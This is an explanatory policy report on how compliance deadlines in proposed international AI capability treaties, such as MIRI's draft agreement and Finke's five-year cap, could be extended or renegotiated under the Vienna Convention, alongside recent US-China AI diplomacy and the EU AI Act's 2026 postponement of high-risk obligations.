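# Renegotiating compliance deadlines in binding international agreements on AI capabilities

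## How treaties set deadlines and the legal ways to change them

An international agreement on AI capabilities would be a treaty in which states promise to keep the AI systems developed on their territory below some limit. The limit might apply to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), to the stock of specialised chips a country holds, or to what a finished model can do. The treaty would also set compliance deadlines, the dates by which parties must carry out their obligations. A state might have to declare its chips within a set number of months, stop certain training runs by a given day, or admit inspectors before the end of a year. No treaty limiting AI capabilities is in force as of December 2026, so most of the evidence on what happens when a state asks for more time comes from older agreements. States have missed deadlines, or asked to move them,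 under treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, among others.

If a state bound by an AI limit has finished only half of its register of chips three months before the deadline, the treaty's own terms determine who may grant it more time and on what conditions. Where the treaty has no such terms, this depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make, change and leave treaties. Negotiators can replace several of the Convention's rules on amendment and exit with their own. China joined the Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Largely the same rules would therefore govern a treaty between the two.

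### Four kinds of date

Negotiators have used four kinds of date:

- A fixed calendar date. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrialised countries had to end almost all production of CFC gases by 1 January 1996.
- A period counted from entry into force. The treaty banning landmines gives each member ten years, from the day the treaty takes effect for that member, to clear its minefields.
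- An intermediate deadline, by which a party must have done a stated part of the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention required possessors to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous stocks within three years and 20 per cent within five, with everything due after ten.
- The expiry of the treaty itself. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026, as the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad (2026), in *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط*, noted.

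If a treaty sets a fixed compliance date, a state that ratifies late has less time to comply. Starting the period when each state joins gives latecomers the same amount of time, but under an AI limit, a country that joined a year after its rivals could go on training for a year longer than they could. Intermediate deadlines let a state's partners see that it is falling behind while they can still do something about it. For example, a state that has declared a tenth of its chips when the treaty called for half will probably need more time at the end.

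If the parties to a treaty cannot agree to move a compliance deadline, the obligation stands and a state that isn't ready is late. An expiry date has the opposite effect, because the obligation ends for every state, including those that met it, unless the parties agree to move the date. The default outcome, meaning what happens to an obligation if the parties fail to agree on a change, determines which states must persuade the others. A state must do this if it wants to delay a compliance deadline or keep a limit that is about to expire.

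### Routes to a later date

The most orderly way to change a deadline is an extension, a later deadline that the parties grant under a procedure already in the treaty. The treaty usually specifies who may apply and which body decides, and it may require applicants to submit reasons and a work plan. The deciding body may be the conference of the parties, where all member states meet, or an executive council, a smaller group of members that oversees the treaty between conferences. Some treaties also set a latest possible date for any extended deadline. Members accepted the procedure when they ratified the treaty, so they do not need to ratify an extension, and a state that obtains one in time does not breach the treaty by missing the original deadline.

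An extension normally helps one applicant, while an adjustment changes the treaty's schedule for all parties at once, again without fresh ratification. The Montreal Protocol allows adjustments, but states have rarely agreed to anything similar elsewhere, presumably because a government that loses the vote may be bound by a date it opposed. Adjustments are legally binding because the parties consented to the procedure in advance. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, on amending multilateral treaties, applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, as an adjustment clause does.

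Without either clause, parties ordinarily change a deadline by amending the treaty text. Article 39 lets parties amend a treaty by agreement and requires no particular form, so two states could in principle move a date by exchanging diplomatic notes, subject to their own constitutional requirements. Amending a treaty with many parties is harder because Article 40 entitles every party to notice of the proposal and a part in the negotiation, and the amendment binds only the states that accept it.

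If twenty-five of a treaty's forty members, including a state that is running late, ratify a one-year postponement, the new date applies between the late state and the other twenty-four. The old date still applies between the late state and the fifteen that did not ratify, because it is the only date both sides have accepted. The state's unfinished register can therefore be overdue with respect to those fifteen members but not the others. Ratification is also slow, so the original deadline may well pass before the amendment takes effect. States can reduce this problem by agreeing to apply the amendment provisionally until then.

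Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits some parties to modify a treaty among themselves, including its deadlines, if the treaty allows it. If the treaty is silent, they may do so only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties and does not depart from a provision essential to the purpose of the whole treaty. A few states might therefore be able to agree to delay an administrative report, but they almost certainly could not agree to let one of them continue a prohibited training run, because the other parties accepted their own limits in return for that state's restraint.

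A conference of the parties may also vote for a later date when no clause expressly gives it that power, but the legal effect is less clear. A decision that all the parties support can count as an agreement about how to interpret the treaty. However, the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna rules, concluded in 2018 that such agreements are presumed to interpret a treaty, not amend it. Reading "within ten years" to mean twelve is hard to justify as interpretation. A unanimous decision may still work in practice, because a government that voted for the delay would struggle to object to it later.

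The remaining possibility is that the other parties tolerate the delay. The state misses the deadline without an extension but keeps working toward compliance, and its partners refrain from punishing it. The obligation still applies, and the state is in breach until it finishes. Many treaties provide a non-compliance procedure for this situation, which uses plans and regular reporting to bring the state back into compliance before anyone considers a penalty. However, under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a party that knows of a breach and behaves as if the treaty continues unaffected can lose the right to terminate or suspend it on that ground. Governments that choose to wait therefore have reason to put their objection in writing.

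### What the Vienna Convention does about lateness

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A state that asks for more time is therefore still bound by the old date while it waits for an answer. Article 27 adds that a state cannot justify a failure to perform by citing its domestic law. This rules out what would probably be a common excuse under an AI treaty, that the legislature had not yet passed a law requiring companies to report their chips.

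How the other parties may respond to a breach depends on how serious it is. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the other side may then terminate or suspend the treaty, wholly or in part. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state that committed it. Any other party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every other party, a rule that closely fits arms control.

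One state's missed deadline could release all the others from their obligations if the breach is serious enough. A late inventory might not be, but continuing a training run above the agreed limit very likely would be. Granting an extension before the deadline removes this danger because the state is then not in breach. The other parties therefore have a reason to grant extra time even to a state they distrust, provided they can accept what it will do in the meantime.

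A state that fails to get more time may also consider leaving the treaty. Article 54 allows withdrawal according to the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Arms-control treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that prompted the decision. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Its obligations continue during the notice period, including any deadline that falls within it. The length of notice also affects bargaining, because partners cannot press a state very hard over a six-month delay if it can leave in three months.

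A change of circumstances is a weak legal argument for moving a deadline, though it is the one most likely to tempt a government that is running late, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts the argument only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A successful plea is grounds for termination, withdrawal or suspension, but not for a new deadline.

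The International Court of Justice read these conditions strictly in a 1997 judgment. Hungary had abandoned its part of a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia under a 1977 treaty. It argued that circumstances had changed, citing the end of communist rule, the project's worsening economics and new knowledge of environmental damage. The Court rejected this argument. It held that the changes did not radically transform what remained to be done, and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, because the treaty had provisions for taking them into account. It added that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

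It would be hard for a state to excuse a missed deadline under an AI treaty by arguing that circumstances had changed unforeseeably. The parties would have signed because they expected rapid technical change, and any clause for revising the limits would be evidence that they had foreseen it. The argument would be stronger if, for instance, new training methods made the agreed measure of computing power nearly meaningless. But that would be a reason for ending or rewriting the limit, and would hardly explain why a state had failed to count its chips on time.

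### Binding AI agreements in December 2026

Diplomacy between the two leading AI powers has not yet reached the point where any of these rules would apply to a capability limit. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also described the date of the next exchange differently. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quoted the White House text as promising it "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council text as promising it "in November 2026". The discrepancy had no consequences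 here, but in a treaty with a deadline for shutting down a training run, it could cause a dispute over whether a state was late.

Specialists expected little from the November round. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo argued that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. States would also need both of these to make most of the declarations required by an AI treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

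Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It also promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent described the most concrete result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding concerns how armed forces use AI systems and does not limit their capabilities. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither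 government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. By early December, neither appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel.

The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce of October 2025 expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

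A wider group of governments has asked for something closer to a treaty body. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Union. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would be a natural place to examine a request for more time, but the call does not create it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that it does not openly propose a slowdown. The United States and China did not sign. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China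 duopoly* (2026) treated their absence as the central weakness, because their bilateral channel has no verification and the two states that matter most have not joined the proposal that would provide it.

The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, has gone further by drafting a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by mid-2025. It requires parties to make sure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to them. It sets no limits on training compute, chips or model abilities. It does not cover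 national defence or most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its main deadline is for reporting on implementation, which each party must do within two years of joining.

The newest deadlines in AI governance do not bind any state. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board review was weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, also by 31 January. A company that missed any of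 these dates would break no international obligation. The EU AI Act sets enforceable deadlines, some of which the EU has already postponed, but it is the law of one jurisdiction. Deadlines for states themselves to declare chips or halt training appear only in draft treaties that no government has adopted.

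## Draft treaties on AI capabilities: their deadlines and rules for changing them

One of the most detailed draft treaties limiting AI capabilities comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI systems from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing systems.

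### Training limits and clocks

The draft measures training compute in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Models near the state of the art in August 2025 used slightly more than that; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because developers have released many large ones that nobody can now recall. None of these limits is phased in, so states would have to observe them from the day the agreement entered into force.

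Article V requires states to gather their larger clusters in facilities declared to the coalition, so that inspectors know where the chips are and can check what they are doing. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (the draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents). Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, far more than a hobbyist would normally spend. The draft would leave clusters of that size unmonitored partly because they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

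The draft gives states the following periods:

| What a state must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Locate and inventory its covered clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities | 120 days from entry into force |
| Submit a register of these clusters | 120 days from entry into force |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Acknowledge another party's concern about its compliance | 36 hours |
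| Answer that concern | 5 days |
| Admit a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site | 24 hours from the coalition's call for it |

Scher and colleagues based the shortest deadlines in their draft treaty on how fast they expect AI to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Their draft gives five, and they suggest that even this may be too long. They hope that if rulings come quickly enough, states will wait for one before sabotaging or attacking another country's data centres, which Article XII of the draft permits as a last resort.

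They do not explain why they chose 120 days for the chips. They think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but that moving chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might first need more capacity. A cooperative government would therefore probably finish counting its chips before it finished consolidating them.

An appendix on finding chips also has a slower timetable than Article V. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners would report smaller covered clusters by day 100, but the authorities would have until "Year 2" to register those between 16 and 100. The appendix's timetable seems more realistic for small clusters, which are hard to spot in satellite images or electricity records. But an explanatory appendix cannot override a treaty's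 articles, so a state that followed the slower timetable would be in breach for a year or more.

Scher and colleagues considered putting a staged timetable into the treaty. For example, states might have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Such a timetable could keep pace with intelligence services as they got better at checking other countries' declarations. But Scher and colleagues worry that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Extending a deadline would carry the same risk, especially for small clusters.

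The 120 days run from the date the agreement enters into force, and the draft sets no separate deadline for states that join later. Under a literal reading, a state that joined after a year would be eight months overdue on its first day. This is almost certainly an oversight, but a real treaty would have to correct it, because nearly every country is meant to join eventually.

### Who can change the terms

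Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, but can admit others. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to technical rules.

The Director-General can change three things immediately if inaction would pose a security risk: the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that Article V covers, and the boundaries of restricted research. This power does not extend to deadlines. The paper includes it because a fixed threshold becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, and cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

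The Council decides by consensus, so a proposed change fails if its members disagree. Each member can also veto decisions of the Technical Body. An amendment to an article takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. The other parties receive the text and an explanation, but they do not vote on the amendment or ratify it. The draft replaces the Vienna Convention's usual rule on amendments. An amendment would work like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, except that two governments would decide for all the parties.

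Other parties can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They can also attend a review conference every three years, which assesses how the agreement is working but cannot change it. The first conference would meet more than two and a half years after the chip deadline.

No clause lets a late state apply for more time. The closest is in Article XIV, which allows the Technical Body to change "specific definitions and implementation methods". A late state might argue that this covers the 120-day period, but the argument is weak because the period appears in Article V, and the same paragraph of Article XIV treats revisions to the articles as amendments. Even if the argument succeeded, the United States or China could veto the change.

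Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration and sets out how states may leave, but does not mention deadlines. Appendix C describes six stages, from a joint American and Chinese declaration to the safe building of superintelligence, but gives no dates. It presents these stages as a hypothetical path and does not recommend it. The agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage, after the two countries have tracked their chips and tested ways of verifying how the chips are used. A government that expected to be slow to comply would therefore do better to ask for a later start than for an extension afterwards.

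### A request for 90 more days

Suppose a medium-sized country has registered all its large data centres by day 100 but is still tracing about 300 small clusters in universities and companies. It expects to finish on day 210, 90 days late.

The government would probably go first to the Director-General, who cannot move the date but could take most of the missing clusters out of Article V for a month by raising the minimum size of a covered cluster from 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. But the draft reserves this power for security risks, and a state's slow paperwork is unlikely to qualify. The change would also apply to every party. If it began on day 120, it would lapse on day 150 without the Council's approval, 60 days short of the time the country needs.

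The government could then recommend an amendment. The Director-General would pass this to the Executive Council, which has no deadline for answering, while the applicant has 20 days left. If the United States and China both agreed, the Council would circulate its proposal to all parties, and the new date would be binding at once. If either objected or failed to reply, the deadline would not change. Article V sets a single deadline for "each Party", so replacing 120 with 210 would give every country another 90 days, including those whose declarations the others most want to see. An amendment for one named country would avoid this.

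From day 121, any party could raise a concern about the missing clusters. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Council could ask the Technical Body to recommend a solution. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend Protective Actions, which range from seizing chips to military strikes on data centres. An incomplete register would be weak grounds for force, since Article XII requires credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim when a developer breaks the training limits, but not when a government fails to register all its chips.

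The consensus rule could also protect the late country, because it covers all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include finding a violation and choosing a penalty. If the United States wanted sanctions and China did not, the Council would impose none. The country would remain in breach without a penalty or a new deadline, and could continue tracing its clusters. The Council might instead require extra monitoring until the work was done. Extra monitoring is the closest thing in the draft to a non-compliance procedure, but it would not require the country to submit a plan or finish by a set date.

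The country could also use the reporting cycle to gain the same 90 days less honestly. If it filed its register on day 120, the first update would be due on day 210. The government could submit an incomplete register, not mention the gaps and fill them in with the update. This would still breach Article V, and inspectors who found the missing clusters first might well conclude that the government had hidden them. But an open request for more time would draw attention to the failure and require the consent of two governments, so the draft gives even a country that is merely slow some reason to hide its gaps.

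Leaving the agreement would not solve the problem either, because no government would accept the conditions for withdrawal to avoid a 90-day delay. A party must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must move its covered clusters to places the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable.

If the United States or China missed a deadline, it would be in a much stronger position than another state would be. It would need only the other's consent for more time, and it could block a finding against itself. The other could still take Protective Actions alone if it had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, and the Council would review them only afterwards. A dispute between them over a late register would therefore depend much more on how each interpreted the other's delay than on the formal procedure.

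MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft, gives the two countries less control. It has the same 120-day deadline, but includes a conference of the parties with one vote per state and a 15-member Executive Council that takes most decisions by majority. A country that needed more time would have to persuade more governments, but no single government could block a majority. A medium-sized training run may proceed if the agency that runs the treaty has not responded within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, and states may appeal against excessive delays. This extension clause was evidently included in case the agency was overworked, but the draft gives governments no similar option.

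### An agreement that ends unless its parties renew it

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and its articles do not specify when the limits should loosen. The accompanying report suggests some possible conditions for loosening them, such as years of success in research on controlling AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the question of when to loosen the limits as the main problem. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute like MIRI's, and that they cannot switch off each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

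Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions, and the cap would rise once states had met them. The parties would have to accept these conditions within the five years. If they could not, they might agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

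The two-year extension would prolong the agreement itself, so it would not help a state that was late registering its chips. Finke's paper does not cover deadlines of that kind.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether a condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether states keep a plausible way out if their assessment of AI changes.
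- Verifiability: whether all parties can tell that someone has met the condition.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks them in that order. He assumes that governments willing to sign would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, when states accepted inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Precedent would then matter less to these governments. They would also expect large economic gains from advanced AI, so it would be more valuable to know accurately when development is safe. Sovereignty comes second, presumably because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and in his scenario other states could not stop it by disabling its chips.

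His ratings are qualitative judgements:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
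| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The fixed time limit scores badly on accuracy because the passing of five years does not show that AI has become safer. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to expand, and companies would know exactly when to lobby for its end. Finke accepts these drawbacks because everyone can verify a date and the time limit gives the parties time to work out better conditions. He borrows the idea of leaving some terms for later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding cuts to a later protocol. He thinks AI moves too fast for that sequence, so he would impose the limits on AI first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

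Finke combines a time limit, a withdrawal clause and conditions specified later. He rates the first two low on accuracy, his most important criterion, and could not rate the third. The proposal therefore depends on the conditions that the new organisation writes. Finke would require them to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and he rates this sort of preparedness high on accuracy. Yet he calls measuring such progress an open problem and expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce no clear majority, so five years may not be enough to settle the question.

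He kept the notice period for withdrawal short because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to match its leading members, who would need time to respond. He set it at about four months, the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Most of the 86 international agreements he used for comparison have longer notice periods. If every country able to develop frontier AI had joined, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

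### What happens in a deadlock

Under the MIRI draft, the limits remain unless the United States and China both agree to loosen them, so either country can preserve them indefinitely. Finke's plan favors governments that want to resume development. He does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions for relaxing the limits nor an extension, but he writes that the agreement should end after five years, so it would presumably lapse, as New START did.

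Deadlock in the MIRI draft can also leave limits too loose, because they revert to the numbers the Council last approved. Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient training method and the Director-General cuts the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If either Council member refuses to approve the change, the cap returns to 10^24 after 30 days, even though a run of that size has become more dangerous.

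Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide whether the agreement moves to its next phase. This would stop a minor party from making the agreement lapse by blocking the new conditions, but the designated states would still have to agree among themselves. He allows only one two-year extension, which sets a limit of seven years unless the parties write a new agreement.

The choice between these defaults depends largely on which failure seems worse. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a limit that lasts too long reduces economic growth somewhat, while one that ends too soon could lead to human extinction. MIRI's default is clearly better on that view, provided that states sign the agreement and stay in it. But a government may refuse to sign if its main rival could keep the limits in place forever, or it may sign and later cheat. Finke's low sovereignty rating for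 agreements without relaxation conditions points to this difficulty. A five-year term is easier to accept, but it would be a poor choice if the agreement lapsed just as AI became more dangerous.

The two plans would also affect a late state differently. Under the MIRI draft, a state refused more time would still have to register its chips indefinitely, and would lose them if it withdrew. Under Finke's terms, a state that could cite extraordinary events could leave in four months, only a month longer than the delay it had asked for, so its partners would have much less power to hold it to the deadline.

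### Drafts with fewer dates

Other proposals avoid some of these problems by setting fewer deadlines. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and requires safeguards above 10^21. States must report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but no article sets a deadline for doing so. A government that reported slowly would therefore not miss a deadline, but other states would have no clear date after which to complain.

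The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, or, for later members, 30 days after they join. It prohibits possessing and using AI systems above the cap as well as developing them, whereas the MIRI draft lets existing models stay in service. Every member would therefore have to withdraw any models above the cap by the day the treaty took effect for it, and the text has no extension clause for states that need longer.

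Miotti's treaty requires a review conference at least once a year, compared with once every three years in the MIRI draft. A state struggling to comply could raise its case there, but the conference may only discuss changes to the thresholds. Because the treaty has no amendment procedure, the Vienna Convention's rules would apply, and a new deadline would bind only the states that accepted it. An international agency would later adjust the cap, and could lift it after finding compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, but states would first have to negotiate the agency's creation. Withdrawal takes six months, compared with four in Finke's draft and twelve in MIRI's.

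A conditional treaty depends more on findings than on dates. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and recommended rigorous oversight of any development above a compute threshold. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, explained in a summary of the paper that a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. The paper also describes a similar proposal by Cass-Beggs and others, which would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available.

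A developer under such a treaty would have to show that its system was safe enough before a pause could end. This condition fits the purpose of the limit better than a fixed date does, and it would do better on Finke's accuracy criterion. But governments can dispute a judgement about risk much more easily than a date, and states that had already quarrelled over a missed deadline would probably quarrel over the findings too.

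### The authors' caveats and published objections

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study. They leave many details to unwritten annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip. Any register would depend on that definition. They also warn that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. For example, if developers needed far fewer chips, registering large clusters would provide less assurance, and a state that met every deadline could still pose a threat.

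Their report answers the objection that the plan is slow to implement and leaves too many chips in existence. A country that decided to break the agreement could use chips it already had and might succeed before others could stop it. If the chip industry had been dismantled instead, rebuilding it could take a decade or more. The report accepts this danger and admits that its balance between safety and cost may not be the best one. The plan relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. The lack of an extension procedure is therefore more serious, because a late register leaves a gap in that verification.

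The most common objection is that governments do not want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. The historical point is fair, but if governments rushed a treaty through after a crisis, they would have less time to find their chips before the 120-day period began, and more of them would probably miss the deadline.

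A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary argued that dominant states resist giving up advantages or accepting costs they consider disproportionate, as large economies have done in climate negotiations. The MIRI draft accommodates this by giving the United States and China control over every change, but smaller states might then hesitate to accept deadlines that only those two could move.

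The earlier MIRI version also states that its drafters were not policymakers and were not well versed in international law. This may explain why the later draft has no deadline for states that join late and no procedure for states that miss a deadline. Experienced treaty lawyers would probably add both, and could do so without changing the limits on training.

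## The EU AI Act: postponing obligations when technical standards are late

Governments have already changed the compliance deadlines in one binding set of multinational AI rules, the EU AI Act. The Act is EU legislation that applies in all 27 member states, not a treaty between rivals. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, changed the dates by passing another law. The Council can normally pass a law if 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, support it. A new date therefore applies even in a state whose government voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. In this respect, the change worked much like an adjustment under a treaty. But the Act's duties fall mainly on companies, and a government that dislikes the new dates cannot withdraw from the Act without leaving the EU.

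### The timetable before and after

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. The most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, border control or lending. Lawyers call these stand-alone systems. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Providers of both kinds must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

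| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
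| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. Providers of those systems gained 16 months, and providers of systems in regulated products gained 12.

### What was late

The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, regulators presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

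In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The bodies were still working on the rest.

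The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It did not open a consultation on a draft until 19 May, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had warned in January that the guidelines needed more work to give companies legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act, or the independent bodies that would assess certain systems before sale. Their governments could vote in the Council for a later date.

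### A readiness trigger or a fixed date

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once companies had the means to comply. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. Without such a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

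These last two dates were outer limits, so a finding of readiness could only bring the duties forward. It would have affected stand-alone systems only if it came before 2 June 2027. The Commission would also have had a good deal of discretion, because the supporting measures could include its own guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules it can adopt when standards are missing. It could arguably have made the finding before CEN and CENELEC had finished their standards.

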